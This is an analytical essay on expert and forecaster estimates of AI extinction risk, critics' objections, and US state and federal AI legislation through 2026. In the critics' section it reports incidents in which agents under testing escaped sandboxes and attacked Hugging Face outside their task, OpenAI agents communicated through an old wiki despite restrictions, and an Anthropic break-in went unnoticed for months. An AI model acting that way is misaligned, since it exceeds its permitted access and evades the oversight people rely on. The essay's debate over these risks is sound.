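Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. If people who gave a chance of 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 34% of those contacted, rather than 51%, which is still a large minority. The sample may also err in the other direction, because it probably underrepresents staff at frontier companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

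Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among people at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked a similar question, worded slightly differently, before the event. They had chosen to attend.

AI systems cannot provide an independent check on these estimates. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was 10%. The models had probably absorbed the published surveys in training. People read those surveys too, so another expert who says 10% may partly be repeating earlier answers.

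### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people) within five years. The experts answered for both slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

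| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Any single estimate therefore depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives it a one-in-four chance, and treats every other case as slow, would get a risk of 4% by 2100.

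These figures are far below the Delphi panel's, mainly because the event is so much worse. The institute also asked about a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would be by 2031. For the experts, that implies roughly a 16% chance by 2031 (a quarter of 62%).

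That is lower than the 21% the Delphi panel gave to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though the institute's event can have any AI-related cause and requires far fewer deaths. The Delphi scale includes harms such as lost privacy, which may explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that the Delphi panel was more pessimistic, even on similar questions.

According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, Bloomberg treats the institute's polls as the best attempt available because the institute checks forecasts against events when they come due. Accurate forecasts for the next few years would be encouraging, but they would not show that anyone can forecast 2100.

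### Individual estimates of p(doom)

People who follow AI often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among researchers and has no fixed definition. Axios points out that some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

The same person can give very different answers depending on how they define catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a chance of about 50% that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% that AI would take over. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton also gave two estimates, above 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's views into account.

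Several recent figures come from current and former staff of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts them at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that both spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) add a reported figure of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

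| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Median 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No time limit |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 2% or 10% | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100, with slow or rapid progress |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
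| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe | None stated |

Hinton gave the ten-year figure on the BBC in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. According to Axios, he told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are making "a wild guess". LeCun also regards all such figures as guesses, and his own is at least a thousand times lower.

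Comparing these estimates requires accounting for the different periods they cover. If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years means about 1.05% a year, which would bring the total chance to about 54% by 2100. The institute's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives a less deadly event a 10% chance by 2100, or about 0.14% a year. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a yearly risk at least seven times as high.

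Small changes in wording can also distort a figure. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* correctly quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but its summary says "this decade", which ends about four years after he spoke. If the risk were constant over time, his 10% over ten years would be about 4% by then. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he did say that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

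### How soon?

The risk is unlikely to be constant over time, because most people who fear extinction expect the danger to rise sharply when AI surpasses humans. Much of the disagreement about the next ten years is about when that will happen. Someone who thinks superhuman systems have a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of causing extinction soon after, would put the ten-year risk at 10%. If the same person thought the chance of arrival was only 5%, the risk would be 1%.

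Christiano has one of the shortest horizons. He warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He gives no number, and a meaningful risk may still be well below 50%. Hinton's two ranges suggest that he also expects much of the danger soon, since a 10% risk within ten years would be at least half of an overall risk of 10–20%.

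The typical AI researcher expects human-level machines much later. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, Portfolio reports. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved 17 years closer between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so it may have moved again since. The 2024 survey also predates most of the progress in AI agents on which Christiano and Amodei base their warnings.

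The same researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. That is 56 years after their 50% date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply, even though such machines should be able to do every job. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. The gap shows that wording can greatly change forecasts about unfamiliar technology, and the answers about extinction may be just as unstable.

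Specialists in AI progress tend to expect faster change. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was bolder in a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (listed among the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). These dates depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own improvement, and the evidence for that is still mixed.

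A median date of 2042 for human-level AI means a 50% chance that it arrives by then, and some of that chance may fall in the next two or three years. Researchers who expect it around 2042 could therefore still support preparing for an earlier arrival.

### Is a small probability enough?

People can want AI development to slow down without thinking a catastrophe is likely. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Advocates of a slowdown or halt usually justify it by the expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive gives an expected loss of 830 million deaths. At 0.01%, the upper end of LeCun's estimate, the expected loss is still 830,000 deaths.

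Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers. They say that governments strictly control risks, such as those of nuclear power, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Whatever the expected loss, a policy is justified only if it reduces the risk by enough to outweigh the harm it causes. Suppose that delaying AI for ten years would lead to 10 million deaths by slowing medical progress, a figure invented for illustration. The delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 10% could easily believe that it would, but someone who accepted LeCun's figure could not, because even eliminating the risk would reduce it by less than 0.01 points.

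Advocates can justify almost any sacrifice by also counting the people who would never be born. If extinction prevented a trillion future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be equivalent to 1,000 deaths. But the same reasoning would also justify giving in to absurd demands, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the most pessimistic commentators on AI, named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you doubt him, he raises the promised reward until it outweighs your doubt, so anyone could rob you this way if you always chose the option with the highest expected value.

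Most of the warnings do not depend on this trick, because one in ten is not a tiny probability and 8.3 billion lives are at stake even without counting future generations. The greater problem is that nobody can show the figure should be one in ten. A critic could just as easily invent a 10% chance that halting AI would leave humanity defenceless against some future plague, and the two guesses would cancel out. To choose between them, people need evidence about the steps that would lead to each disaster.

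In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Long-range extinction estimates are hard to disprove. Suppose you start out thinking that a 10% and a 0.01% chance of extinction over ten years are equally plausible. If humanity survives the decade, you should shift only slightly, to about 47% confidence in the higher figure and 53% in the lower, because survival was likely under both.

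Some of the shorter-range forecasts are easier to test. Williams thinks humanity probably has less than three years left unless governments or companies act. By 2031 it will also be clear whether AI has caused an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, and whether cybercrime has followed the Forecasting Research Institute's projections. The institute's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI advances slowly and $70 billion if it advances rapidly.

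## What do critics say against the calls, and how good are their arguments?

Some critics think the danger from AI is imaginary or greatly exaggerated. Others distrust the people who warn about it, or believe the warnings themselves do harm. These objections need different kinds of evidence. A company could emphasize a real danger to attract investors, and a sincere warning about a real danger could still produce bad laws.

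### Are today's models a dead end?

Yann LeCun is the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award who is not deeply worried. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not concerned "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they get, because they learn mostly from text and have no working model of the physical world to plan with. He does expect other kinds of AI to reach it. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes systems that would learn such a "world model" and have some of their objectives built in. If he is right, superintelligence is a long way off and engineers will have time to design safeguards into it.

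In talks in 2023, LeCun supported this view with a calculation. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of sending the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, LeCun's formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 1,000-token answer a 0.004% chance, so models would almost always fail at long tasks. The formula is sound, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and the evidence is against LeCun on this point. Models now run their own code, detect errors and try again, and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete, have risen steeply since 2023.

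Recent mathematics also counts against the broader claim that such models cannot reason. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) mentions a computer-checked proof that appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Williams says others have verified it, although Common Dreams called the claim unverified at about the same time.

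A computer can check a proof automatically, so success in mathematics is weak evidence against LeCun's main point, which concerns planning in the physical world. He may still be right. But an AI system does not need to understand the physical world to break into a bank's computers or speed up software research, and several of the risks in the warnings would remain even if language models never matched human abilities overall.

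LeCun's explanation of the 2026 incidents is partly right. He told Fortune that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Hardly anyone defends the sandboxes, but nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they had recognised that the attack was outside their task. If companies adopt the strict isolation that scientists demanded in October and the escapes stop, LeCun's claim that such incidents are "totally preventable" will look much stronger.

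### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case against alarm in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

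Some critics argue that a breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the invention of a method, not the development of products that use it or their adoption by people and organisations. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because letting them learn from mistakes on the road is dangerous. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

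Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can step in as problems appear, as they did when they added curbs on automated trading after the 2010 stock market Flash Crash.

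*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption and strict "speed limits" on progress. The speed-limit argument has at least one important gap, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. According to Williams, METR found in November that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling, so this is the strongest sign yet that using AI in AI research has begun to speed up progress significantly.

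In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treated the speed of laboratory progress as largely irrelevant because they thought the risks came mainly from deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. In a follow-up, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak in others.

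They say the incidents support another of their claims, that danger will grow gradually enough for people to respond. The agents misbehaved clumsily and left traces long before they could do serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading of the known cases, which now include OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. But nobody knows how many incidents remain hidden. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months, and a more skilful system might leave fewer traces.

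So far, the theory's predictions have held up better in the economy than in the laboratory. National employment figures are much as it would predict. The critics who proposed it have also moved closer to the people they criticise, since they now consider AI-driven cyberattacks an urgent risk and want defences against biological and military risks too. Williams, who sympathises with these critics, argues that even the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Governments would still need to prepare for a slower change, though they would have more time to do it.

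### Are the scenarios too vague to take seriously?

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, calls the arguments for AI doomsday "sci-fi" that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report on CityNews. The same report quotes Jacob Coxon admitting that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Sceptics can reasonably ask what there is to guard against if the people who fear extinction cannot say how it would happen.

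In reply, Stuart Russell told the news agency AFP that people cannot explain how a superintelligence would wipe them out, just as a chimpanzee could not have explained how humans would wipe out chimpanzees. He is right that the lack of a specific scenario does not prove that AI is safe. But the same argument applies to any imagined superior being, so it does not show that a superintelligence is coming or that it would be hostile. Russell stressed that his fears about extinction do not concern current systems.

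Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI engineer who objects that extinction claims cannot be disproved, takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, although she is sometimes counted among those who dismiss it. Mediafax quotes her warning that current models are so unreliable that using them to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She objects that speculation about extinction lacks quantifiable evidence, while engineers could rigorously assess a hazard like this one today. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two veterans of environmental debates, similarly recommends examining each path to disaster, because new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones and the remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes.

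That is good advice. In ordinary safety engineering, the operator of a hazardous plant has to show that it is safe, and a lack of reliable numbers counts against the operator. Applying Khlaaf's standard to AI companies would require much more proof from them than they now give, which some sceptics may not welcome.

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that disagreement about AI's future rests largely on views of history that nobody can prove. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modern believers in ever-faster progress have extrapolated similarly from computer chips. Expert surveys have the same problem. Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on polls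 in which about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters themselves had run.

Sceptics have made wrong forecasts too. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of these forecasts, thinks growth normally follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Williams adds that in 2022, forecasters with strong records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025.

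A poor record on both sides is a reason for wide uncertainty, not for a low probability. Fisher and Severini most sharply criticize people who call the transformation inevitable, and they accept that a more modest version is defensible. The case for precautions needs only the modest version. David Thorstad's objections to the theory of power-seeking weaken that case more, because they concern a particular step in the argument.

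### Do the people who warn stand to gain?

Some sceptics say that frightening claims make AI look powerful and worth large investments, according to *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report in Prothom Alo. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings when the warnings grew loudest in September. Anthropic has since gone public, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. Guerrero-Saade suspects that talk of doomsday also helps companies recruit.

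LeCun's criticism fits this theory poorly. He calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and considers Dario Amodei deluded, which would make Amodei sincere. He blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, though Amodei denies being an adherent. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the companies want a slowdown to escape the enormous cost of a race that none of them can win. These three explanations are unlikely to all be true of the same person, who would have to be boasting to investors, deluded and looking for a way out of the race.

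A reputation for danger also hurts a company's business. AFP reports that Washington's concern about hacking abilities delayed recent releases from both companies. The prospect of the government blocking a product may put off investors, even if they like the idea of a powerful one.

Critics also suspect that companies want rules to shut out their rivals, which is more plausible. LeCun sees this as a greater danger than extinction, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. Compliance with a safety law has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. A limit on the rate of progress could also help whichever company was ahead when it took effect.

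The leading companies have mostly not lobbied for the strict laws that this plan would require. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked American senators to license powerful models, but Time magazine reported a month later that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California safety bill, SB 1047, that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train and so exempted nearly every start-up. Anthropic asked for changes that softened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November call for limits, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict state AI laws.

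The companies may still be self-interested, but this record suggests that they have wanted light rules more than rules that keep out competitors. The law that Amodei now proposes would be a better test, because its waiting period would delay Anthropic's own use of its models. Once legislators start drafting the law, observers can see whether the company's lobbyists defend that waiting period.

Warnings also come from people who gain little or lose money by giving them:

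- David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.
- Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there vested and, according to Mowshowitz, has pledged to donate his equity, which presumably comes from his earlier job at OpenAI.
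- Alexandr Wang works for Meta, which has been on the stock market since 2012 and has no share offering to promote. He warned in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. An industry-wide slowdown might still help Meta catch up.
- Alan Turing and I. J. Good warned about machines surpassing people before there was an AI industry to advertise.

Nobody is entirely disinterested, since even academics can gain attention, book sales or research grants. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun, one of the critics, was raising $1 billion for his own approach while predicting a "big bubble explosion" for his competitors. His new company, AMI Labs, will look like a much better investment if language models are a dead end.

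Motives affect how much weight a person's word deserves. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should raise that only to about 14% on hearing the warning. Motives don't affect evidence that outsiders can check, such as the records of the Hugging Face attack. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) sensibly conclude that the company heads may well have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but that dismissing the danger on that ground could be catastrophic.

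Some critics object to the authority that AI insiders claim or are given, without accusing anyone of insincerity. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender and the essay's writer complain that journalists believe whatever people inside the industry say, whether enthusiasts or pessimists, and label everyone else "sceptics". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, sees a claim to power in the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep people safe from it.

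The critics have a point about the coverage. Coxon's post set off a worldwide debate, though he was a 27-year-old researcher repeating a claim that others had made for years. But the warnings do not come only from industry insiders. Very few of the specialists in the Delphi survey worked at frontier AI companies, and that panel was more pessimistic than most.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

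AI systems already discriminate against some people, help fraudsters and spread false information. Attention, legislators' time and research budgets are limited, so focusing on superintelligence may divert them from these problems. Timnit Gebru made this kind of complaint about the 2023 pause letter. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* adds that an agenda about hypothetical machines spares companies from questions about what they do now. Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that the harms are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

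Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about various AI risks.

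Participants in general were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Because the researchers assigned the headlines at random, this result is good evidence against the idea that fear of extinction simply replaces other worries.

The experiments do not settle the larger dispute. Reading a few headlines is a poor substitute for years of news coverage. People can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but time and money are limited. A legislator who cares equally about biased hiring software and rogue agents may have room for only one bill. The experiments also do not show what newspapers would have printed or what foundations would have funded if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could look for such effects by comparing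 committee hearings, grants and news coverage before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, though they would have to separate its influence from that of ChatGPT.

American politics in 2026 offers some informal evidence against crowding out, because concern about one AI problem seems to have brought allies to another. In a podcast transcribed in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centres combined with fear of misaligned agents over the summer. Many on the left had regarded AI risk as a marketing trick, and she credits Senator Bernie Sanders with changing their minds.

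Warnings can also encourage the race they are meant to prevent. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who believes superhuman AI is inevitable has a strong reason to build it first. The industry's history supports them. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI's dangers and decided to build it themselves, and Coxon heard the same reasoning from his colleagues. This objection has the best evidence of any about the effect of warnings, but it applies much more to claims that superhuman AI is inevitable than to calls for everyone to stop.

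### What would slowing down cost?

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that warnings will lead governments to take drastic measures, an argument they developed in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The blogger Stephen Downes, who does not share their view, picks out three objections to such measures: they restrict people because of harms that have not happened, they limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for any harm, and they bypass normal government processes. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient and hold AI companies liable for what their agents do.

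Resilience helps against many dangers whether or not the worst predictions come true. Liability works well if the harm is small enough for the company to pay for, but no company could compensate the world for an engineered pandemic. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable only if society can recover from the first serious case. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether the harm will come gradually, in small incidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, though this is their least certain prediction.

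The most common political objection is that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Donald Trump has said he does not want restrictions that would make America "come in second". How soon that would happen depends on the size of the US lead and how much the US slows. If the US is L months ahead and continues at a fraction f of China's pace, China catches up after L/(1 − f) months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the lead was six months. With that lead, China would catch up in six months if the US stopped completely, in a year if the US continued at half China's pace, and in two years if it continued at three-quarters.

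The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by one country alone, much weaker against a modest slowdown, and has little force against an agreement that China also keeps. The main uncertainty is whether China would keep one. The ChinaTalk panel observed that Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot were still working at full speed.

Delaying AI would also postpone its benefits. The same panel discussed how an eighteen-month pause would delay cancer cures. As with the ten-year delay considered earlier, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would reduce the chance of extinction.

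Both losses from a pause would probably be smaller if AI is a normal technology. If hospitals and laboratories take decades to absorb new tools, they could spend an eighteen-month pause learning to use the models they already have, and few cures would be delayed. Large losses are likely only if AI will be powerful enough to transform medicine within a few years. The warnings are about systems that powerful, so it is hard to argue both that a pause would lead to millions of deaths and that the systems it would delay pose little danger.

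## How have the calls changed national law and politics?

By early December 2026 the European Union and several American states had binding laws aimed at severe AI risks, but the US Congress had passed none. People who had warned about those risks helped shape the laws, as did voters, companies that lobbied against strict rules, and attacks in which AI agents broke into companies' computers. Dates help to separate these influences, because an attack in July cannot explain a law written by June. Sponsors' explanations and wording borrowed from other documents also help, although politicians have reasons to name whichever cause is popular.

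### A federal order that one election undid

American senators discussed the most severe risks before many of them took talk of extinction literally. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and suggested to Altman that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks later.

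In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order came five months after the extinction statement, but it also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, and ChatGPT's success would have forced any government to address AI. A president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, and Donald Trump revoked this first federal result of the calls on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

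### The states went first

In 2024 California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a way to shut them down and to hire an outside auditor every year. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, which several large developers opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that a rule based on a model's cost and size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

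Newsom then asked a group of academics for alternatives, and Wiener drew on their report to write SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 requires much less of companies than SB 1047 would have, with no mandatory audits or means of shutdown. The scientists' support had helped SB 1047 pass the legislature but had not persuaded Newsom to sign it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

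New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits, a requirement that California dropped. The lawyer Jonathan Tam adds in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Connecticut has chosen a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

The calls, together with a few state legislators who had worked on the subject since SB 1047, are a likelier cause of the main state laws than the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which came after them. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by June 2026 analysts at the law firm DLA Piper had noticed that a draft federal bill seemed to draw on the California, New York and Illinois laws.

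Rep. Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents the draft as extending leading state laws to the whole country. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The later FRONTIER Act repeats this definition almost word for word in the text published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Legislators have adopted the campaigners' word "catastrophic" but apply it to much smaller events. Grey and Segerie's threshold of 800 million people is 16 million times higher than the legislators' threshold of 50.

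Congress has so far let states pass their own AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote protected the frontier safety laws, but it is weak evidence of senators' views on catastrophic risk, because the moratorium threatened many other laws too. By July 2026 legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Most of the state laws it lists concern matters such as hiring, privacy and deepfakes.

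### Does a new model need Washington's permission?

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The order also set agencies deadlines of 30 and 60 days to strengthen their cybersecurity. This emphasis suggests that the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos worried officials more than any open letter did.

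In practice, though, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in the same month that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. A company that sells one model worldwide cannot easily release it without exporting it, so an export licence can work much like a permit to release it.

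The Cato Institute's libertarian critique, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, says officials gave little or no justification for the controls. It adds that Emil Michael, a senior member of Trump's AI task force, expects the government to use them again on a company that does not "cooperate".

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it from the public. Earlier, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) had questioned whether it was really voluntary. In October, Conner (2026) described a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In December,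 Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The largest American companies therefore seem to need the government's consent, in practice, to release their most capable models. No published rule requires this, so it is an inference from the government's leverage and from outsiders' accounts. A release against the government's wishes would test it better. Nobody outside the process can tell which smaller developers, if any, also need consent.

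The Cato Institute warns that officials could use unwritten power to punish a company whose model they consider "too woke", since they need not publish their reasons. A licensing law might avoid this problem by setting criteria and letting a company appeal.

The government also has few people to do the testing. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money.

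### From "hoax" to the White House Accord

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei urged a slower pace, Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever wanted rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Eight days later he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

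A week after that speech, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding.

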